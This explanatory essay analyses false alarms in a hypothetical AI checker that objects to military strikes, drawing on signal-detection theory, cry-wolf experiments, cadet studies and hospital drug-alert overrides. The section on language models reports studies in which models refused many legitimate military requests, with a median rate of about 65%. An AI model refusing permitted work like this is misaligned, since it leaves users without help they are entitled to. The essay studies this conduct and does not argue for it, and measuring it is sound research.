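A checker's designers can work out the best threshold from how harmful each of the two errors is. They need the likelihood ratio of the evidence about a strike, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the strike were bad than if it were sound. For example, a satellite image of a playground might be thirty times more probable if the target were a misidentified school than if it were a real barracks.

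By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a strike is bad, given the evidence, are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Letting the strike through has an expected cost equal to the chance that it is bad times the cost of a missed bad strike. Objecting has an expected cost equal to the chance that it is sound times the cost of a needless objection. The checker should object when letting the strike through has the higher expected cost, and rearranging the terms gives the rule:

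Object when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a needless objection / cost of a missed bad strike)

Swets and colleagues credit this result to the signal-detection theorists Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Each cost in it is the difference between the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of the right one. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, give an example from a 1991 study of lead poisoning in children. A missed case cost $6,159, mostly in indirect costs, and a detected case cost $4,361, so a miss added $1,798. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear. A miss was therefore about 17 times as costly as a false alarm.

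At a base rate of 0.5%, the first factor in the rule is 199. If a missed bad strike does 100 times as much harm as a needless objection, the checker should object whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds about 2, which means whenever the chance that the strike is bad exceeds 1 in 101. Objections right at this threshold will be wrong 99% of the time, even though the threshold is optimal.

A commander usually has to decide whether to act on the objections as a group. At the 8% predictive value there are eleven false alarms for each hit, so heeding every objection is worthwhile if missing a bad strike is more than eleven times as harmful as a needless objection. An appendix from the National Academies gives a comparable medical example, in which a disease affects 1% of patients and a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. With the best threshold, the test catches 42% of the sick and wrongly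 flags 1% of the healthy, so only about 30% of the positive results are right.

If a needless objection counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed bad strike as 100, the strike checker's original threshold is also better than the higher one. Without a checker, the 50 bad strikes add up to 5,000 units. At the original threshold, the 5 misses and 498 false alarms add up to about 1,000. Raising the threshold until half the objections are right makes the checker more believable, but the 22 misses and 28 false alarms then add up to about 2,200, more than twice the harm at the original threshold.

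That result holds only if commanders heed every objection. Suppose they heed every objection at the strict setting but override some at random at the original setting, because so many there turn out to be wrong. The strict setting is then better once they override more than about 30%. The rule for the best threshold leaves this out because it assumes commanders respond to objections the same way at every threshold.

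The best threshold also changes with the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel consider a rather weak tuberculosis test, with a d′ of 1, in three places. In all three, they assume that a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Place | Base rate | Best false-alarm rate | Best hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 1.6% | 14% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka, Zambia | 0.87% | 78% | 96% |

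The test should flag most healthy people in Lusaka and hardly any in the United States, even though the consequences of its errors are the same in both places. A strike checker tuned for missile sites in a desert would likewise be much too strict about when to object in a crowded town. People easily forget to adjust the threshold. Swets and colleagues report that the makers of early HIV tests chose their thresholds for screening donated blood, and that nobody changed them when clinics began testing people in groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000.

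### Who decides what a missed strike costs

The cost ratio does not follow from the mathematics, and people disagree about who should set it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make moral judgments, because how sure they need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should only report how probable the hypothesis is and leave accepting or rejecting it to others. Isaac Levi thought scientists should accept hypotheses, but for scientific reasons alone. Kaivanto and Steel, who review this debate, start from Rudner's position and take the costs as given.

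A checker on Jeffrey's principle would never object, but would display "8% likely to be mistaken" and let the commander decide. The commander's decision would still imply a ratio between the harm of a missed bad strike and the harm of a needless objection, but nobody would have written that ratio down or could review it. Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a threshold to the ratio that would justify it. On their method, the 90% and 5% setting at a base rate of 0.5% makes sense if a missed bad strike is about 117 times as bad as a needless objection. An officer who demands that half the checker's objections be right is in effect setting the ratio at about 4, though the officer would probably not describe the demand that way.

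Officials have reasons to avoid stating how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital should detain to prevent the release of one violent patient. Stating a ratio invites criticism, which Swets and colleagues regard as a benefit because nobody can correct a judgment that rests on intuition alone. In *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, Herzog (2016) found the same reluctance among health care decision makers, some of whom were unaware that their threshold implied a ratio.

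Civilians suffer most of the harm when a checker misses a bad strike, while a needless objection may harm the attacker's own soldiers. The attacker chooses the checker's threshold for objecting, within limits set by the laws of war. Additional Protocol I, for example, requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or a house is not in military use, but it doesn't define how much doubt is enough.

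The manufacturer may end up choosing the alarm threshold by default. Swets and colleagues noted in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and said nothing about false alarms. A manufacturer can always meet such a contract by lowering the threshold.

The harm done by a needless objection also depends on what happens next. A radiologist might reasonably act on a 5% chance of breast cancer because the action is usually another image or a biopsy. If an objection to bombing a fixed building leads to a ten-minute second look, it does little harm, and a low predictive value is easy to defend. If it cancels a strike on a mortar that is firing at friendly troops, several people may die. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a similar dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring the alarms makes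 the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to the signals. A command can wait before bombing a warehouse, but it often can't when troops are under fire.

### Several checks on one strike

So far the checker has made a single judgment about each strike. A real one might separately check for protected sites, nearby civilians, outdated intelligence, disproportionate harm and breaches of the rules of engagement. False alarms add up across these checks, as they do across the long list of prohibitions in Arkin's governor. If five independent checks each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 23% of sound strikes would trigger at least one false alarm.

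Adding checks raises the false alarm rate much more than the hit rate. Suppose each bad strike has one fault, which the relevant check catches 90% of the time. The other four checks would object to that strike only by chance, so the overall hit rate rises only to 92%. At a base rate of 0.5%, the predictive value falls from 8% with one check to 2% with five. In 10,000 strikes, the command would receive about 2,300 objections, of which 46 would be right.

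To bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 5%, the designers would have to cut each check's rate to about 1%. Unless the checks also got better at telling real problems from false ones, each check's hit rate would then drop from 90% to 73%. Scientists who run many tests at once also accept more misses to get fewer false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel note that particle physicists announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a result less than about 3 times in 10 million.

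Checks that rely on the same data tend to raise false alarms on the same strikes, so false alarms increase less than this calculation suggests. But these checks also tend to miss the same errors, so a second check on the same faulty database adds very little protection. Repeating one check, for instance at planning, before takeoff and before release, also adds false alarms, though to a lesser extent, because each new batch of data can trigger another one.

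Designers can also require a second test to confirm the first, which removes many false alarms but may remove too few when the base rate is low. Swets and colleagues cite a 1991 calculation for a company that screened its employees for HIV, where about 3 in 1,000 were infected. An employee who tested positive on both the screening and confirmatory tests still had only a 13% chance of being infected.

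### Accuracy in tests and in the field

Developers measure hit and false-alarm rates on test cases, and the rates may be worse in use. In a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, researchers simulated network traffic and inserted attacks. Axelsson reports that hit rates fell sharply for kinds of attack absent from the detectors' training data. False alarms did not rise, but he suspected this was because the harmless traffic in the test resembled that in the training data. A real network would also have produced new kinds of harmless activity. He also expected attackers to study a detector once it was on sale and vary their methods.

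For a strike checker, the harmless background is the ordinary life of a country at war. A checker trained on one city might object to wedding tents or grain stores in another. At a base rate of 0.5%, doubling the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% would halve the predictive value to 4%. The stricter checker, with its false-alarm rate of 0.45%, is more sensitive to such increases. If it wrongly objected to one more sound strike in every hundred, its predictive value would fall from 50% to 24%.

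A rate that low is also hard to confirm. A checker that raised no false alarms in a test on 300 sound strikes could still have a true rate of 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. To establish a rate below 0.45%, testers would need about 660 sound strikes with no false alarms, and they would have to be certain that every strike was sound. Swets and colleagues warn that cases with a proven answer tend to be the easier ones. In medicine these are often patients whose disease had advanced far enough for surgery, and among strikes they would be the ones that somebody investigated.

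The same equipment can also perform very differently from place to place. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks with ultrasound or electrical currents. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every uncracked specimen. Swets and colleagues report that base averages ranged from about 55% to 95% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. These inspectors were people reading a display, but units that share one strike checker could differ similarly if they set their own thresholds or fed it data of uneven quality.

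### How often language models refuse military requests

No one has published the false-alarm rate of a working strike checker. The nearest recent measurements are of language models, which sometimes refuse legitimate military requests because their developers trained them to avoid helping with violence. Refusing to answer a lawful request is similar to wrongly objecting to a strike, though not quite the same error.

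Published refusal rates vary widely. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 queries written by US Army veterans to 31 publicly available models. The rate of outright refusal ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with a median of about 65%. Some models also gave evasive answers, up to 21.3% of the time. The veterans chose realistic queries that a model was likely to refuse, so these rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary military work. FitzGerald and his colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models.

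*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the laws of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, and most models refused none of the questions. The selection worked in the opposite direction, because reviewers had screened the questions to avoid violence. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of them, about a twentieth of its rate on the veterans' queries.

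*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment that gives a rough counterpart to the hit rate. Eight models received 322 prompts that sought violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. These were older models, and the prompts were openly unlawful, unlike a request to strike a school that everyone believes is a barracks.

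At a base rate of 0.5%, a checker with a 90% hit rate would be right in 21% of its objections if its false-alarm rate matched the 1.7% refusal rate on the screened questions. If it matched the 65% median refusal rate on the veterans' queries, fewer than 1% of its objections would be right. A language model's false-alarm rate on ordinary strike requests probably falls somewhere between the two, but it will remain unknown until someone tests models on a representative sample of those requests.

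## How people respond in experiments to alarms that are usually wrong

If 0.5% of strikes are bad, a checker that flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the others will be wrong in eleven of every twelve objections. It can stop the bad strikes it flags only if commanders act on its objections despite that error rate. For decades, psychologists have put people, mostly students at computer screens, in milder versions of this position. The best-known result is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond late or not at all to true alarms after a run of false ones.

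The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how people respond to false alarms in electric-shock experiments, which he collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Three successive warnings, A, B and C, preceded a shock, and the volunteer had three minutes to take protective action. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began. To create a false alarm, Breznitz announced a shock and then called it off, and people showed less fear when he announced the next one. He suspected that the link between their fear and their protective action depended on when they decided to act, so he used the instructions to control when they decided. However, his volunteers were protecting themselves, whereas a commander who heeds an objection to a strike is usually protecting strangers.

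### Slow answers and missing answers

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues varied the predictive value of a warning in the laboratory and timed people's reactions. People reacted more slowly when fewer of the warnings were true.

How much a slow reaction matters depends on what the alarm does. If a checker only warns, the strike may go ahead before the commander reads the message. With a soft stop, a slow answer only delays the attack, and the danger is that the commander will override the stop very quickly, without reading the objection.

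In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often and how quickly 138 undergraduates responded to cockpit alarms that interrupted a demanding computer task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% followed an all-or-none strategy. In his dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) reported that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

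Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of them, that person makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while someone who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If missing a true alarm is much worse than answering a false one, the best policy is to answer them all. The students who went to extremes therefore had a better strategy than matching, provided they chose the right extreme.

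A commander who matched would heed about 8% of the checker's 543 objections, or 45. If the commander chose them at random, only about 4 would be right, and 41 of the 45 bad strikes the checker had caught would go ahead. If a missed bad strike again does 100 times as much harm as a needless objection, matching would cut the total harm by only about 7%, while heeding every objection would cut it by 80%.

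But a response rate alone doesn't prove that people are guessing. Someone who used the alarms perfectly, checking every one and acting only on the true ones, would also respond at a rate equal to the predictive value.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer suggested distinguishing two habits that are easily grouped together as trust. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. He did so after an experiment in which people adjusted only partly to the quality of a warning and kept responding to worthless ones until the end.

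Commanders comply with a strike checker when they hold a strike it objects to, and they rely on it when they skip their own checks on a strike it passes. A rational user would base compliance on the share of objections that are right (only 8% here) and reliance on the share of passed strikes that are sound (above 99.9%). So a commander could sensibly doubt the checker's objections and still trust it when it passes a strike, at least for the kinds of error it can detect.

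Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat compliance and reliance as separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they monitored a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to report each failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group had a spoken alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group had an alarm that was never false but missed 32 of the failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

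In the group with false alarms, silence always meant that the gauge was fine, so the students didn't need to watch it until the alarm sounded. They seem to have watched it anyway, because they steered worse even before any alarm. Their average steering error was 243, compared with no more than 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid.

False alarms also made the students worse at judging the gauge. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.04, compared with 2.61 in the group whose aid missed failures and 3.03 among students with no aid. This was mainly because they agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They ignored few true alarms, confirming 93% of them. Overall, they reported a failure in about 30% of the trials without one, compared with 7% in the group with the perfect aid. The equivalent error with a veto would be calling off sound strikes.

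Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses seem to damage only reliance. The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and the aid's false-alarm rate of 80% was sixteen times the strike checker's.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while watching for other aircraft, with an alert that was right in 75% of encounters. In one experiment the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In the other, a lower threshold changed this to 4 misses and 16 false alarms. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less with the alert but steered better, presumably because they spent less time looking for conflicts it might have missed. Wickens and Colcombe thought the extra false alarms were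 justified. But even at the lower threshold, 42 of the 58 alerts were right, so this alert was much more reliable than a checker whose alarms are nearly always wrong.

The effect of false alarms may also depend on how difficult the task is. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, notes that most of the experiments in which false alarms did more damage than misses used difficult detection tasks. In another study, easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. A commander can rarely see at a glance whether an objection is false, so the experiments with difficult tasks are probably the better guide to how commanders would respond.

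### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how unreliable an aid must be before it does more harm than good. Reliability here is the share of all cases, alarms and silences together, that the aid gets right. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with an imperfect aid and without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

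Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, redid the analysis using effect sizes. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they put the crossover at 65%, with an interval of 39% to 72%. The crossover could not have been estimated without the only two studies that found an aid making performance worse. Both came from one research group and used similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley.

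Neither figure is much use for judging a strike checker. When bad strikes are rare, silence is usually correct, so even a program that never objected would score far above both. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with an air traffic program that predicts conflicts between planes. It scored well above the crossover when they counted a large set of correct silences, but below the bottom of the interval when they counted none.

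It would be more useful to know how low an aid's predictive value (the share of its alerts that are right) can fall before the aid stops helping, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between predictive value and benefit. Some aids with low predictive values helped a great deal. In one artificial search task, only 23% of the aid's alerts were right, yet students did much better with the aid than without it.

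In that task, and in the others where an aid helped despite a predictive value below 60%, people had only the aided task to do. In the two studies that found harm, people did several tasks at once in a simulated flight. Twelve studies are too few to prove that this made the difference, but the pattern suggests that an officer who only reviews objections would cope with false alarms better than a commander who is also running a battle.

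### Missing what is rarely there

Reviewing objections is also difficult because people tend to miss things they rarely find. In a study published in *Nature* in 2005, the vision researchers Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled, overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who had looked at one picture after another without a tool gave up sooner on the next.

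Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that much of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group responded with experiments using more realistic luggage, where allowing corrections did not eliminate the effect.

A commander who looks into an objection is also searching for something that usually isn't there. The checker does make the search easier, because bad strikes are 8% of the objections but only 0.5% of all strikes. This puts the commander close to Wolfe's 10% condition. If the commander studied every objection and missed 16% of the bad strikes among them, 7 of the 45 would slip through. The same 10,000 strikes turn out very differently depending on how the commander treats the objections:

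| What the commander does | Bad strikes that go ahead, of 50 | Sound strikes called off |
|---|---|---|
| Heeds every objection | 5 | 498 |
| Studies every objection, missing 16% of the bad strikes | 12 | few |
| Heeds a random 8% | 46 | 41 |
| Overrides every objection | 50 | 0 |

The 16% may be optimistic, since a school that every database lists as a barracks is harder to recognize than a tool someone is looking straight at. Even so, the gap between 12 and 46 is large. Much depends on whether people investigate alarms or just guess which ones to believe.

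### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

Controllers who guide planes between US airports use a program that projects each plane's speed and heading. It flashes an alert when two planes look likely to come too close within the next two or three minutes. Many of these alerts are false, so the cry-wolf effect should appear there if it appears anywhere. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined the radar tracks around 495 alerts. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

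Controllers at the centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. The group's 2009 conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and adds that more false alerts were not associated with more planes getting too close to each other. Controllers had often changed a plane's course before the alert appeared. The group saw no need for major changes to the program.

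This evidence is stronger than most of the laboratory work in one respect, because the controllers were professionals doing their real job with lives at stake. It also fits the idea that checking is what matters, since controllers watch the same planes on their own screens and can often see whether an alert is false.

Even at the worst rate of false alerts, 58%, the other 42% were right, about five times the strike checker's share. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a modest effect. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) reports higher field estimates, with 62% of conflict alerts for planes flying between airports and 91% of warnings about planes flying too low judged unnecessary. But these estimates are based partly on how often controllers responded, so alerts that controllers wrongly ignored could have been counted as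 unnecessary.

A commander rarely has anything like the controller's radar screen. The most complete picture of the target is usually the file everyone relied on when deciding to strike, and rereading it won't expose an error in it. The commander needs to see the checker's own evidence, such as a recent image showing a playground.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

People who respond less to a poor alarm may also be showing good judgment. If three quarters of the alarms are false and each one interrupts important work, a person who answers fewer of them has correctly learned that the alarm is usually wrong. On this view the problem is the alarm, and urging people to take it more seriously would make them worse at their jobs.

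Whether overriding is right depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and on whose harm the commander counts. For the strike checker, the break-even point is where one miss is as bad as eleven needless objections. A commander who thinks mainly of harm to friendly troops may consider a miss less bad than that. Overriding is then rational for that commander, but it can still be the wrong decision.

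Experiments also suggest that people are bad at judging how useful a warning is. Meyer's participants kept heeding worthless warnings, but people can also neglect good advice. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes people working with an aid whose d′ was 3, about the same as the strike checker's. On each trial the aid gave a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty. Participants benefited so little from the aid that their results came close to the predictions of the least efficient models. They combined their judgments with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of human collaborators combine theirs.

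Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, measured how much people would pay for a warning signal that might be wrong. Their 207 participants faced a possible loss of $20, which they could avoid by paying $5 for protection. Participants offered too much for poor signals and too little for good ones. When the loss was unlikely, and false alarms were therefore more common, they did not lower their offers enough as the cost of false alarms rose. Neither attitude to risk nor skill with probabilities fully explained the pattern, and Ugarov and colleagues think people treated false alarms and missed warnings alike. Officers who chose a strike checker in this way would accept too many false alarms, which other officers would then have to handle.

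### West Point cadets and machine advice

Few experiments of this kind have used soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups were similar in age, and everyone had been to university. The study looked at automation bias, which is trusting a machine more than it deserves, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right.

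Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random. Each participant did ten rounds, and in the five easier ones the picture always showed enough to tell whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile.

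In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as sex and performance in practice, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers less in general, so they may partly have been more stubborn. They had some reason to be, since they got 77% of the practice pictures right and the public only 52%. But cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two.

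The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and they conclude that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to bias. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet they count 516 such trials for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). Advice that is right at random should contradict people only half the time, so the "rejections" may include many cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

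The finding about wrong advice is better supported, and it is mildly encouraging for a military that uses AI to suggest targets. It is weaker evidence of how officers would respond to an objection. The cadets got advice in nearly every round, and it was right half the time, whereas a checker objects to few strikes and, at a low base rate, most of its objections are wrong. A twelve-minute survey with ten rounds is also too short to show whether people grow tired of an adviser or what habits they form over months or years.

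The cadets could freely change an answer seconds after giving it. By the time a checker objects to a strike, analysts may have spent days on the target, lawyers may have approved it and aircraft may be on their way. The commander would have to stop the strike because a machine objected, and explain the delay to superiors. Following an objection is therefore much harder than following advice was for the cadets, and we can't infer from the 3.9% and 8.3% figures how often officers would do it.

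In a closer parallel, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

If an AI system proposed the target, a veto leaves the commander with conflicting recommendations from two machines. Too much trust in the targeting system, a form of automation bias, could then make the commander quicker to override the veto.

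## Overridden drug warnings and patient alarms in hospitals

Most experiments on alarms are short, and few of the participants are responsible for anyone's life. Hospitals have years of records from professionals who have that responsibility. The alert that interrupts a doctor's drug order is a soft stop, meaning the doctor can override it. It is the closest well-measured parallel to a machine's objection that a commander can override.

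### From the order to the override

*Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, by Topaz, Seger and colleagues, describes how drug allergy alerts work at two large teaching hospitals in Boston. Staff first record the patient's allergies in a database. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with that list. A match is definite if the patient is allergic to the drug ordered, probable if the two drugs belong to the same group, and possible if they belong to different groups that can provoke the same reaction, as penicillins and cephalosporins sometimes do. If the software finds a match, it shows the doctor both drugs, the type of match and the patient's past reaction, if anyone recorded it. The doctor then either cancels the order or overrides the alert and types a reason.

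Topaz and colleagues analyzed 611,192 drug allergy alerts from 2004 to 2013. Only 12% were definite matches between the drug ordered and a recorded allergy. Many of the recorded "allergies" were side effects such as nausea, and only about a third of the reactions were of a kind the immune system might have caused. A patient who once felt sick after taking codeine could therefore set off an alert on every later order for a related painkiller.

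Drug interaction alerts work in much the same way, except that the software compares the new drug with the others the patient is taking.

The reasons doctors type often fail to show why they went ahead. In Boston, about half of the reasons were that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which is informative. Another 31% were classed as "other", and some of those were a single letter. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons in use at ten US sites, some of which had nothing to do with drug interactions. Doctors also used the reasons to leave the problem to a colleague, who often couldn't see them.

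*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that doctors at a hospital in Alabama informally admitted that they expect false alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the menu's default. If most vetoes from Arkin's governor were false alarms, an operator might well come to tick off its list of prohibitions with as little thought.

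### How often prescribers override

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The 46.2% figure comes from a study of six types of alert at a US teaching hospital, led by Karen Nanji. Doctors at that hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*. So even within one hospital, the override rate depends a good deal on which alerts researchers include.

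In Boston, doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. They may have been losing patience, but the mix of alerts also changed. Opioids set off 39% of the allergy alerts at one of the hospitals in 2002 and 48% at the two hospitals over the study period, and doctors override opioid alerts more than most. This probably explains only part of the rise. Even if the extra opioid alerts had all replaced penicillin alerts, which doctors overrode 74% of the time, they would have added only about 1.3 of the 4.3 percentage points. Repeated alerts may explain some of the rest if they became more common, because doctors overrode 90% of them, compared with 77% of first alerts.

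Recent studies mostly report even higher rates. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020. The software interrupted 7.7% of drug orders, not much more than the 5.4% of strikes that the hypothetical strike checker flags at a base rate of 0.5%. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, have the largest sample, 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The pumps alert staff when someone programs an unusual dose or a sudden change of rate. Souza and colleagues work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. They published in September 2026, but their data end in 2020.

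Prescribers override some alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines an alert that appears only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescribers accepted most of these alerts. They overrode 60% of those for patients who had already had such a drug, but only 4% of the rest.

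| Source | Setting | Alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Two Boston hospitals, 2004–2013 | 611,192 allergy alerts | 86% |
| Alanazi and colleagues | One Saudi hospital, 2020 | 7,098 interaction alerts | 92% |
| Masud and colleagues | One Alabama hospital, 2023 | 101,492 allergy alerts | 99% |
| Souza and colleagues | Infusion pumps at 90 institutions, 2014–2020 | 3.8 million alerts that staff could override | 96% |
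| Painkiller study | Patients with certain genes, 2020–2024 | 2,361 alerts | 37% |

### Which overrides were right

Reviewers check the patient's chart to judge whether an override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, teams of pharmacists, doctors and nurses first wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier research. They judged an override appropriate if the doctor's reason met the criteria and the chart supported it. For example, "patient has tolerated this before" would count if the records showed earlier doses without problems.

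The results vary greatly by type of alert. The ranges below come from the individual studies in the review's tables. Some ranges in the review's summary differ, apparently because the summary mistakenly lists two override rates as rates of appropriateness.

| Type of alert | Share that prescribers overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
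| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Age of the patient | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Allergy alerts are the clearest case of justified overriding. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 of them. Doctors overrode 81% of the alerts for inpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. But at Nanji's hospital, reviewers found only 2.2% of overrides appropriate for kidney alerts, which ask the doctor to change a drug or dose because the patient's kidneys clear the drug poorly. A hospital that looked only at its overall override rate would miss this difference.

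Some of the variation comes from the reviewers. In one study of intensive care in 2016, reviewers judged none of the overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, while in another that began the same year, reviewers judged 82% appropriate. The doctors are unlikely to have differed that much. Reviewers within a study usually agree well. Poly and colleagues report kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But reviewers who share a set of criteria can agree with each other and still disagree with reviewers in another study.

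Agreement is also weaker when reviewers have to use broader judgment. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues, 2022), two physicians reviewed 405 interaction alerts at two Swedish health centers and decided whether each called for further action. They agreed on 86% of the alerts, but kappa was only 0.44 because both answered "no" most of the time and would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Reviewers who audited overridden objections to strikes would face the same problem, since most of the objections would be false alarms.

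After discussing their disagreements, the Swedish physicians decided that 35 of the 405 alerts, or 9%, justified further action. This is close to the strike checker's 8% predictive value at the low base rate. In most of the other cases, the patient's doctor was already doing what the alert recommended, such as running regular blood tests, or the advice didn't fit the patient. The share of alerts that justified action rose with the software's own severity grade, from none of the 199 in the mildest category to 16% in the middle category and four of the nine in the most serious one.

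A doctor who judged every one of these alerts correctly would still override roughly 90% of them. But as with the students who answered cockpit alarms, we can't tell from the rate alone whether someone is checking the alerts or guessing.

Alerts can also prompt many useful corrections even when staff override most of them. Staff in the infusion pump study overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override, but they changed the settings after the remaining 136,000, about one in 28. Souza and colleagues can't tell how many of the original settings would have hurt anyone, but if even a small fraction were serious mistakes, the alerts may have been worth having.

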